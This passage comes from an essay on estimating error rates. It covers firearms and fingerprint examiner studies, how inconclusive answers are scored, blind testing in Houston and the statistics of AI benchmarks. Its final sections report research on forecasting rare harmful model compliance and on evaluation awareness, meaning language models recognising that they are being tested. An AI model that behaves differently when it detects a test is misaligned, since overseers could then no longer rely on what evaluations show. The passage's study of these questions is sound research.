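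The 18% figure comes from an extreme hypothetical case. In it, 9.4% of all guns leave marks so misleading that examiners report a false match every time one is compared with another gun, and examiners err in 0.6% of all other different-gun comparisons. Two guns picked at random would then produce a false match about 18% of the time. But a sample of 37 guns has about a 2.6% chance of containing none of the misleading ones, and in that case the study would probably come out about as well as it did. A conventional 95% interval excludes an error rate only if it would make such a good result less than 2.5% likely, so 18% stays in. Real guns surely don't divide into two such distinct groups, and 18% is not a plausible estimate of the error rate. But the example shows that a sample of 37 guns provides little information about rare guns that leave misleading marks, however many examiners look at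 them.

Defenders of the studies have responded to several criticisms. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes the design of the FBI and Ames study, which aimed to validate current practice by testing qualified examiners from accredited American laboratories. That answers the criticism that the wrong kind of person took part, but it doesn't show whether those who volunteered were better than average. AFTE, the firearms examiners' professional association, objected that a Maryland court had begun its account of the field by discussing whether every gun's marks are unique. It said that nobody can prove uniqueness and that current guidance already limits what examiners may claim.

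An earlier dispute concerned studies in which examiners sort a set of bullets. A federal committee of firearms specialists defended this design because examiners often begin real cases by sorting ammunition. In its addendum, PCAST (2017) replied that witnesses testify about whether a bullet came from a particular gun, and that sets give hints. If the right gun is always among the options, an examiner can work by elimination. Such studies had underestimated false positive and inconclusive rates more than 100-fold. The Department of Justice had said that PCAST overlooked numerous suitable studies, but the department had none to add when asked.

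In *Towards cumulative forensic science*, Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) give a more moderate reply. They argue that one of these flaws need not make a study useless, because the study can still contribute to a larger body of research. But they agree that the body of research has to avoid the flaws and apparently hasn't. This seems about right. Combining a study that used too few guns with others that used different guns will give an informative result. But if all 28 studies attracted unusually careful examiners, the combined error rate would be very precise but would apply only to examiners like them.

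Both sides have a stake in the answer. One of the paper's four authors has been an expert witness for the defence in a criminal case, and some of the text comes from his declaration there, as the paper discloses. The FBI helped run a study of a method its own laboratory uses.

### Zero errors and the rule of three

If a source makes no errors at all in a test, the estimated error rate is zero, which nobody should believe. The upper bound is more useful, and it follows from a short calculation. Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent tests. The probability that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

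(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a test finds no errors in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. When 75 of the FBI's examiners re-examined some of their pairs about seven months later, they made no false identifications in 476 conclusive different-finger comparisons. The rule gives a bound of 3/476, or 1 in 159, and PCAST's more exact figure is 1 in 160. Small sample size is also most of the problem with the 37 guns. Even if none of them was misleading, up to 3/37, or 8%, of all guns could be. Cuellar and colleagues' figure of 9.4% is slightly higher because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.

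The rule also gives the number of tests needed to support a claimed failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, we need n = 3/0.0001, or about 30,000 tests with no failures (29,956 by the exact formula).

| To show a failure rate below | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
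| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Running MAI-DxO on 30,000 cases at 15 cents each would cost only $4,500. But someone would have to find that many realistic cases with known diagnoses, and the benchmark has only about a hundredth of that number.

The tests must also be independent and come from the same mix of cases that the system will handle in use. Thirty thousand questions generated from 300 templates by changing names and numbers may contain little more information than 300 questions. In that case, a perfect score would support a bound nearer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000. If the developer changes the model, the count strictly has to start again, because fixing one fault can introduce another.

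### The limits of testing software

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not demonstrate this. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would still need about 34 years.

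Butler and Finelli argued that this problem remains even if separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours will hardly ever fail together if their failures are independent. But they said independence is itself an assumption about extremely rare events, so confirming it would take as much testing as voting was supposed to save. There was also experimental evidence against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification, and reported in 1986 that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

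Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, and you considered all failure rates equally plausible before the test, the probability that it will run for a further s hours without failing is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

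People who start with more confidence in the program will reach a more favourable estimate, but to be sure of a one-in-a-billion failure rate after a few thousand hours of testing, they must have been nearly sure of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other grounds for such confidence, including good development practice, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, could help but could not justify figures as extreme as one in a billion. They did not rule out software that reliable. A program may well achieve that rate, and decades of service may eventually suggest that it has, but nobody can know beforehand from testing.

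Most uses of AI don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Testing can establish a more ordinary rate, such as one dangerous drug recommendation in 10,000, if someone pays for the test cases. A rate of one in a million is very hard to establish by testing.

### The same questions about AI benchmarks

A benchmark score has sampling error too. For a score s on n independent questions, the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. MAI-DxO's 83% on 304 cases therefore has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, even if we treat the cases as a random sample of very hard cases.

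The formula fails when the test is small or the score is close to 100%, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025). For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right, or 98%, on *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a set of unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The formula gives an interval from 94% to 102%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. An exact method gives 89% to nearly 100%, so the true error rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere from far below one in a hundred to about one in ten.

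Questions that share material cause the same problem as comparisons that share a gun. Many reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Evan Miller showed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that accounting for this can more than triple the standard errors on popular benchmarks. Suppose a test has 100 passages with 10 questions each, and results on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be for independent questions, so the 1,000 questions estimate the error rate about as precisely as 180 independent ones would.

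Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem for AI benchmarks than for forensic studies. The fingerprint researchers know who left each print because they collected the prints themselves. Benchmark writers often have to rely on an expert's answer, which may be wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimates from a sample that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. A perfect model would lose points on many of these, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that is wrong once in 100 questions from one that is wrong once in 1,000.

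As models improve, more of their apparent mistakes turn out to be errors in the test. Chandra and colleagues found that several answers they had first marked wrong were right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. With 50 problems, each such correction raises the score by two percentage points. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 programming tasks that OpenAI's models often failed, out of 500 in a benchmark the company had helped clean up. At least 59% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

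Rechecking only the answers marked wrong biases the score upward, because it can raise the score but never lower it. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, that answer stays marked correct. Such a match is quite likely if the model and the expert who wrote the key picked up the same mistake from the same textbook. These missed errors are the dangerous ones for anyone who will rely on a single output. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

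Contamination means that the test questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out, before any model could have trained on them. It found strong signs of contamination in results on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition whose problems had been online for longer. OpenAI's audit found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmers' fix, or details of the task description, for some of the tasks.

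Using unpublished problems, as Chandra and colleagues did, prevents contamination only until the problems leak or developers start tuning their models to the results. Contamination also matters more when judging a single output than when ranking models. If all the models have seen the test, the best may still rank first, but its measured error rate may be too low for a doctor's next patient, who will not have been in the training data.

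### Extrapolating to rare failures

A model that answers 100 million questions a day and fails badly on one in 10 million will fail badly about ten times a day. A test with 10,000 questions would almost certainly miss the problem, so some researchers try to estimate the rate of failures they have not yet seen.

Language models choose their words at random from probabilities that researchers can calculate, so researchers can estimate the chance of a failure even if it never occurs in testing. A model that refuses a dangerous request in every test may still have had a one-in-a-million chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates this probability for each of a modest number of test queries and looks at the highest values. These grow regularly with the number of queries, much as the highest flood in a century tends to exceed the highest in a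 decade. The paper uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, to extend the trend and predict the riskiest query in a much larger set. Its forecasts held up for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the original ones.

The method assumes that the trend continues and that future queries resemble the tested ones. The second assumption fails if a new trick for getting around the model's refusals spreads online after the test. The method also requires a failure that researchers can describe in advance, such as giving instructions for making a particular chemical. It is harder to apply to a subtly wrong diagnosis, because someone has to know the right diagnosis before they can ask how likely the model was to miss it.

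In importance sampling, an older technique, testers choose inputs on which failures are likely, then scale the results down to match how often such inputs occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on small language models and found that it beat both ordinary random testing and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity.

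Suppose the airline knows that glare can make its crack detector misread photographs, and that 1 photograph in 1,000 has glare. The engineers test 1,000 photographs with glare, and the system misreads 20 of them, or 2%. Glare therefore causes a misreading in 0.02 × 0.001 of all photographs, or 1 in 50,000. The engineers would have needed to test about 50,000 random photographs to expect one such misreading. Now suppose they test 1,000 photographs without glare and find no misreadings. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 1 in 333 on the error rate for those photographs. So although the airline has a precise estimate of how often glare causes misreadings, a kind of failure that nobody has thought of could still be 150 times as common.

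## Should "inconclusive" or "I don't know" count as an error?

Before researchers can report an error rate, they have to decide how to treat cases where the examiner or model gave no answer. In a firearms study by the Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, this decision alone can move the error rate from 1% to 35%.

In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) sent 15 sets of cartridge cases to each of 218 examiners. Each set held three cartridge cases from one gun and a fourth whose origin the examiners weren't told. The fourth came from the same gun in five sets and from a different gun in ten. All 25 guns were new Ruger pistols of the same model. The court cited this study in *Chester*, and it came before the one that Ames ran with the FBI.

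| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

Nobody disputes the 22 false identifications, but they give three different error rates for the different-gun sets:

- 22 / 2,178 = 1.0%, if inconclusive answers stay in the total but do not count as errors. Baldwin and colleagues reported this rate.
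- 22 / 1,443 = 1.5%, if we leave them out. PCAST used this rate, and Kaye (2016), in *PCAST and the Ames Bullet Cartridge Study*, gives it a 95% interval from 0.96% to 2.30%.
- (22 + 735) / 2,178 = 35%, if they count as errors.

How inconclusive answers are counted matters less when examiners seldom give them. In a study of handwriting examiners, 114 wrong attributions gave a false positive rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the researchers had in effect counted inconclusive answers as correct, and that leaving them out would raise the rate to 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, responded that they had not counted inconclusive answers as correct when calculating the rates of correct answers. That is a fair reply, but a court that hears only the false positive rate won't know how the inconclusive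 answers were treated.

Examiners in the Ames study differed in how readily they answered "inconclusive", and poor marks do not explain their 735 inconclusive answers. They judged only 2.3% of the known cartridge cases unsuitable for comparison and answered "inconclusive" for just 1% of the same-gun sets. On different-gun sets, 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive", while 45 did so all ten times, producing 450 of the 735 inconclusive answers. Baldwin and colleagues attribute these differences to training and agency policy. The FBI, for example, does not let its examiners rule out a gun based on its fine marks unless they have a gun of the same make and model available. Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry (2021), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, likewise found stark differences between regions with different norms for training and reporting.

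### Can declining to answer be a mistake?

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in *(Mis)use of Scientific Measurements in Forensic Science* (2020) that an inconclusive answer can be an error. If it never counts as one, an examiner can get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. They see the examiner's task as reaching the conclusion that the evidence supports, so an examiner who could have ruled out a gun but answered "inconclusive" has failed, and may have deprived an innocent suspect of helpful evidence. They add that when one examiner eliminates a gun and another calls the same comparison inconclusive, at least one must be mistaken. They propose that a panel of independent experts, or a majority of the study's participants, decide for which comparisons "inconclusive" is the correct answer.

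Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied in 2021 that an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong. In their view, as summarised in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024), the examiner is saying that the available evidence is insufficient. Their view is most convincing for a badly smudged fingerprint, where "inconclusive" is the only honest answer. If that answer counted as an error, examiners would have a reason to guess, and some guesses would incriminate innocent people.

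Arkes and Koehler use signal detection theory to analyse the problem, and *How to make better forensic decisions* also applies the theory to examiners. Pairs of items from the same source tend to look more alike than pairs from different sources, but the two groups overlap. The examiner sets an upper similarity threshold for identification and a lower one for elimination, and declines to decide on anything in between. Moving the thresholds apart reduces the number of errors and answers without making the examiner any better at telling the groups apart. A low error rate can therefore reflect caution rather than skill. *A call for open science in forensics* makes this criticism of the later FBI and Ames study, in which examiners declined to decide on well over 40% of the comparisons.

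Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, object to Dror and Scurich on logical grounds. They argue that two items either share a source or don't, and that an error is an assertion that contradicts whichever is true. An examiner who abstains asserts neither, so makes no error. They also object that scoring answers against a panel's judgment would replace a fact the researchers know with an opinion. An examiner who correctly identified a gun would be "wrong" if the panel preferred "inconclusive". Dror and Scurich accept this consequence because they think a conclusion without a justified basis is a mistake even when it happens to be true.

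A lucky guess is weak evidence of how the examiner will do next time, but a panel is a poor way to detect one. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, a paper on the FBI and Ames study, mentions an earlier panel of 13 firearms examiners that was unanimous on only 7 of 20 sets, all 7 of them same-gun sets.

Biedermann and Kotsoglou are right about what "error" means, but they dismiss the abuse of "inconclusive" too easily. They say that an examiner who always abstained would soon be out of business. The 45 examiners in the Ames study who never cleared a gun in the different-gun sets show how an examiner can abstain heavily and keep working. They must have identified at least 210 of their 225 same-gun sets, since all 218 examiners together gave only 11 inconclusive answers and 4 eliminations on same-gun sets. Such an examiner would still give the police their identifications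 but would never clear an innocent gun owner. The harm Dror and Scurich have found is real, even if "error" is the wrong word for it.

### Dividing inconclusives between examiners and items

*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, by Amanda Luby and Joseph Kadane, offers a compromise. Suppose eight examiners judge the same four items, and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two examiners declined everything and the other six declined nothing, the examiners are responsible. If all eight declined the same item and answered the rest, the item is responsible. Real studies fall in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate how much the share of inconclusive answers varies from examiner to examiner, and how much it varies from item to item:

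examiners' share = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

They then treat this share of the inconclusive answers as failures and add it to the ordinary errors. A statistical model corrects for differences in which items examiners saw. For different-finger pairs in the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, the examiners' share is 20%, and the failure rate is 4.2%, compared with a reported error rate of 0.1%. For different-gun bullets in the FBI and Ames study, the share is 87% among examiners who made at least some eliminations from fine marks. Their failure rate is 51%, compared with a reported 0.8%.

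The contrast suggests that fingerprint examiners largely agree on which prints are too poor to judge, while firearms examiners differ from each other in the rules they follow. But the examiners' share of the variation also depends on which items the researchers chose. If they added prints so smudged that every examiner declined to judge them, the items would vary more and the examiners' share would fall, even though the examiners judged prints the same way as before.

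Biedermann, in *'Inconclusives'* (2026), welcomes the attention to individual examiners but asks how a share of inconclusive answers can be potential errors if no single one of them can be. He also insists that "inconclusive" describes an examiner's answer, not the item, which can only be easier or harder to judge. He proposes abolishing all three categories and having experts report the strength of the evidence on a continuous scale. A smudged print would then get a likelihood ratio close to 1, and nobody would have to decide how to score it.

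### What one report is worth

Swofford and colleagues at NIST ask two questions instead of arguing about whether "inconclusive" is an error. The first is about method performance, which is how well a method's results distinguish items with the same source from items with different sources. The second is about method conformance, which is whether the analyst followed the method's procedures in this case.

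They want researchers to publish how often examiners gave each answer for each kind of pair, because any single error rate discards information. In their example, two methods both have false positive and false negative rates of 1%. With the first method, examiners answer "inconclusive" for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs. With the second, those percentages are reversed. An inconclusive answer is therefore evidence of different sources under the first method, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 for a common source, and evidence of a common source under the second, with a ratio of 4.

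The counts from the Ames study give a likelihood ratio for each answer, a measure that Guyll and colleagues proposed in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023).

| Answer | Share of same-gun sets | Share of different-gun sets | Likelihood ratio for "same gun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 98.6% | 1.0% | 98 |
| Inconclusive | 1.0% | 33.7% | 1/33 |
| Elimination | 0.4% | 65.2% | 1/178 |

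Someone who hears "identification" can use the first row without deciding whether an inconclusive answer is an error. In the second row, an inconclusive answer was strong evidence that the guns were different, yet Luby and Kadane cite a report that prosecutors may use inconclusive results as evidence of guilt. The evidence was weaker in the bullet data from the FBI and Ames study, where inconclusive answers were three times as common for different guns as for the same gun. In the 2011 fingerprint study, however, they were 2.2 times as common for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. A lawyer therefore cannot know which side an inconclusive answer favours without data on the method that produced it.

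Kaye's likelihood ratio of 64 for an identification covers only the comparisons that examiners answered. It should be 65, because examiners identified 99.6% of the same-gun sets they answered, not 98.0%. The ratio of 98 is higher because it also counts the fact that the examiner reached a conclusion as evidence, since examiners did so in 99% of same-gun sets but only 66% of different-gun sets. The ratio of 65 is right for someone whose prior odds already account for the examiner having reached a conclusion.

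Both ratios assume that examiners decline as readily in casework as they did in the study. Suppose they had answered all 735 comparisons they declined, and wrongly reported a match in one of every ten. False identifications would have risen from 22 to about 96, and the likelihood ratio of an identification would have fallen from 98 to about 22. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and probably pessimistic because most abstentions in the study came from examiners who always abstained. But the example shows how a low error rate can come from declining the hard cases. That rate no longer applies when examiners stop declining them, for instance because a detective is waiting for an answer or because nobody is running a test.

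Method conformance addresses part of this problem. Swofford and colleagues call an identification inappropriate, even if it is true, when the analyst reports it with less matching detail than the method requires, because the method's test results no longer apply to what the analyst did. A false identification can likewise be appropriate if it met the method's criteria. This distinction keeps what is sensible in Dror and Scurich's position without redefining error. But conformance requires written criteria, and fingerprint and firearms examiners rely largely on judgement. Swofford and colleagues accept that laboratories without detailed procedures will struggle to show that their results came from a reliable method.

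### Selective prediction

In machine learning, letting a model decline some cases is called selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk at each level of coverage. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied the trade-off between risk and coverage in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010).

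In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 830 right, the same 83% as MAI-DxO. Researchers sort the answers from most to least confident and calculate what would happen if the model gave only the first 200, the first 400 and so on.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk | Error rate in the last 200 answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 5 of 400 | 1.3% | 2% |
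| 60% | 20 of 600 | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 70 of 800 | 8.8% | 25% |
| 100% | 170 of 1,000 | 17% | 50% |

When the model declines 40% of the questions, its error rate on those it answers falls from 17% to 3.3%. Its knowledge has not changed, and declining 40% at random would leave the rate at about 17%. The gain depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

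The 3.3% error rate is an average over all the answers the model gives at 60% coverage. Among the 200 least confident of those answers, 7.5% are wrong. If a doctor responds to "I don't know" by telling the model to give its best guess, the last two rows apply, and 150 of those 400 additional answers are wrong. A developer who advertises a 3.3% error rate should therefore also state the coverage, and a user who overrides the model's abstention can't rely on that rate.

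Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, an abstention has a loss of c and a wrong answer has a loss of L. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is (1 − p) × L, which is less than c when p is greater than 1 − c/L. If a wrong drug dose is 50 times as bad as having to ask a pharmacist, the model should answer only when it is more than 98% likely to be right. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said* takes a similar approach to examiners, treating "inconclusive" as a decision as definite as identification or exclusion.

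### When benchmarks reward guessing

Most AI benchmarks score a declined answer as zero, the same as a wrong one. Black-box forensic studies have the opposite fault, because an examiner who declines usually loses nothing. Applying the benchmarks' rule to the Ames study produced the 35% figure.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) argues that scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who train and select models for their scores will favour the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no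 credit for abstaining.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that models find difficult.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answers | Score if a wrong answer costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | −4 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores far lower, and a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of zero.

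Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test introduced by Artificial Analysis in 2025, gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. This implies a threshold of 50%, which may suit a trivia question but is much too low for a drug dose. No single penalty suits every user, so a risk-coverage curve is more useful than any one score.

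Swofford and colleagues' demand for the full table applies equally to AI. The lesson of the 45 examiners does too, because a model can also decline as a matter of policy. If a developer has instructed a model to refuse all questions about doses, its refusals don't show which of those questions are hard.

The claim that an abstention cannot be right or wrong applies only partly to model outputs. Two cartridge cases always have either the same source or different ones, but some questions have no answer in the material supplied. The reading test SQuAD 2.0 (2018) includes more than 50,000 questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying passage, and a model that declines to answer them is correct.

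Dror and Scurich also needed a panel to judge whether an examiner could have answered. With a model, researchers can test this directly by repeating each declined question with an instruction to answer and counting how often the model is right. In the invented example above, it would be right on 250 of the 400 questions it declines at 60% coverage, or about 63%. The model was much too cautious if these were pub quiz questions, but right to decline nearly all of them if they were about drug doses. Arkes and Koehler's objection still applies, because deciding whether the model should have answered requires a value judgement about how bad a mistake would be, which is not in any answer key.

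## Do test results hold when the party tested can tell it is a test?

Examiners in black-box studies know that researchers are counting their errors. American rules protecting research participants required that the volunteers in the FBI and Ames study know this, according to *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. An examiner who takes extra care over a test, or declines more of the hard comparisons, may have a different error rate in casework.

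In a blind test, someone slips a case with a known answer into routine work, and the examiner believes it is real. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on declared ones (cited in Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Few forensic laboratories have tried blind testing since. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began blind testing in 2015.

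### Mock cases in Houston

A quality team outside the testing sections invents each case. It takes a suspect's name from an online fake-name generator and a case number from the police records system. For a firearms case, staff fire bullets from guns the police are about to destroy, from their own guns, or from the laboratory's reference collection. If the case involves several guns, they usually mark the ammunition with ultraviolet ink, which the examiner can't see, so they can later tell which gun fired what. The package passes through the police property room like any other, and the request for analysis carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The team aims for invented cases to make up 5% of the caseload, or about one firearms case a month.

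The examiners know that the programme includes mock cases. This does little harm to the measurement, because an examiner who cannot tell which cases are mock has to treat them all alike. But the results apply to laboratories where any case might be a test, and examiners elsewhere may be less careful.

Disguising the cases is difficult. By the end of 2018 analysts had recognised 51 mock cases across the laboratory, including 3 of 25 in firearms. The laboratory had completed 901 mock cases, but examiners knew about 40 of them, so the share recognised was 51 of 861, or 6%. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to pass for a police officer's, so the quality team began writing with their non-dominant hands. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the reference collection. Another said that a gun "smelled familiar" and guessed correctly that the case was a mock, although she had never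 examined that gun. Analysts who spot a mock case win a Starbucks gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a mock pay a dollar. The quality team learns from these reports, but the count leaves out analysts who suspected a mock case and didn't report it.

Hundl and colleagues rate all 901 cases as satisfactory, but a case could get that rating despite a mistake. In one of them, a drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, so the analysis went ahead without it. An ordinary proficiency test would probably not have revealed this, because it comes without the police paperwork. The laboratory responded by adding another check.

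### Thirty-seven definite answers

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 mock cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Eleven examiners made 570 judgements. Nobody could establish the right answer for 12 of these because the ink was missing or had rubbed off, and another 29 concerned items with too few marks to compare, leaving 529 comparisons.

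| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 0 | 106 | 37 | 143 |

The examiners made no false identifications or eliminations, and they answered "inconclusive" for 31% of the same-gun pairs and 74% of the different-gun pairs. Those shares don't show how often examiners reach that answer in ordinary casework, because the laboratory deliberately made many of the cases hard.

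Kaye noted that the perfect score proves little. Examiners gave a definite answer for only 37 different-gun pairs, so by the rule of three the false positive probability among definite answers could be as high as 3/37, or about 1 in 12. (Kaye gave 1 in 9, which seems to be a slip.) The Houston results are therefore compatible with the 1.5% that PCAST took from the Ames study, and with a rate five times as high. For false eliminations, the bound is 3/267, or 1 in 89.

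Even 1 in 12 may be too favourable, because the comparisons were not independent. A single mock case could contain up to 41 items, and examiners compared some items several times. Of the 37 eliminations, 13 concerned bullets. Examiners based all 13 on class characteristics, which are features set by the gun's manufacturer, such as the number of grooves in the barrel, and never ruled out a bullet on its fine marks alone.

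More blind testing would help, but one laboratory cannot do enough of it. At Houston's pace, a laboratory would need about 450 years to collect the 3,000 error-free answers needed to show a false positive probability below 1 in 1,000. A hundred laboratories of the same size could together collect them in under five years.

The results also describe pairs of examiners, because a second examiner checked every comparison and the laboratory reported what the two agreed on. The second examiner normally sees the first one's conclusion. From 2018, when the laboratory adopted a policy for handling disagreements, Neuman and colleagues found only one mock case in which the two differed over a comparison. Hundl and colleagues report a separate set of 40 cases in which managers hid the first conclusion, and the examiners differed in eight. The comparison is rough, because the managers chose those cases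 and the examiners knew about the check, but it suggests that some of the usual agreement comes from seeing the first conclusion.

Blind results from the laboratory that produced a report are still more relevant to that report than a national average. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 21.27* (2024) advises examiners not to present black-box error rates as a measure of accuracy in a specific case, and proposes that they show the court a table like the one above, with data from their own method. A lawyer could see from the table above that an inconclusive answer from Houston is weak evidence of different guns, because the likelihood ratio for a common source is 31/74, or about 0.4.

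### When examiners recognise the test

Examiners in Houston recognised some of the mock cases as tests. Scurich, Dror's co-author in the dispute over inconclusive answers, worked with the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, and others on a 2025 paper comparing these cases with the mock cases that examiners had not recognised. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew the case was a test. If that is a relative increase, an examiner who normally gives that answer in 40% of comparisons would give it in about 57% of recognised ones.

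Other evidence supports this. In a 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues, examiners estimated that about 20% of their casework results were inconclusive, while the share in declared studies has exceeded 50%. But examiners may misremember their casework, and researchers may choose harder samples than the police send in.

Scurich's result supports the worry that examiners decline some comparisons in studies but would answer them in casework. It provides no evidence that these extra answers are wrong, because the Houston examiners made no false identifications or eliminations in any of the mock cases, whether or not they recognised them as tests.

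The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one laboratory where only three of the 11 examiners recognised mock cases. Stout doubts that the result would necessarily hold for the roughly 900 firearms examiners he estimates work nationwide. The disguise also failed by accident, not in randomly chosen cases, so other differences could explain the result. A bullet that looks too clean to be real may be easier or harder to compare, and the examiners who notice such things may be more cautious anyway. A laboratory could settle this by picking half of its mock cases at random and telling the examiner that they are tests.

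Dror argued in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* that the Houston data refute black-box studies as conducted so far. Those data come from three examiners, too few to support that conclusion, and the journal that published the paper reporting them had begun investigating it by March 2026.

### Can a language model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use (deployment). In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measure it by showing a model the transcript of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test. Each model answers up to five differently worded versions of the question, the ones that worked best for that model on a calibration sample. The transcript's score is the share of "test" answers.

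The researchers summarise the scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. Twelve models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89 on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. All three companies have since released stronger models, which can probably detect tests more reliably.

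These numbers depend on how researchers collect the real conversations. In one experiment, every model, regardless of its maker, rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, so a detector may be reacting partly to writing style. The question itself can also suggest to a model that it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

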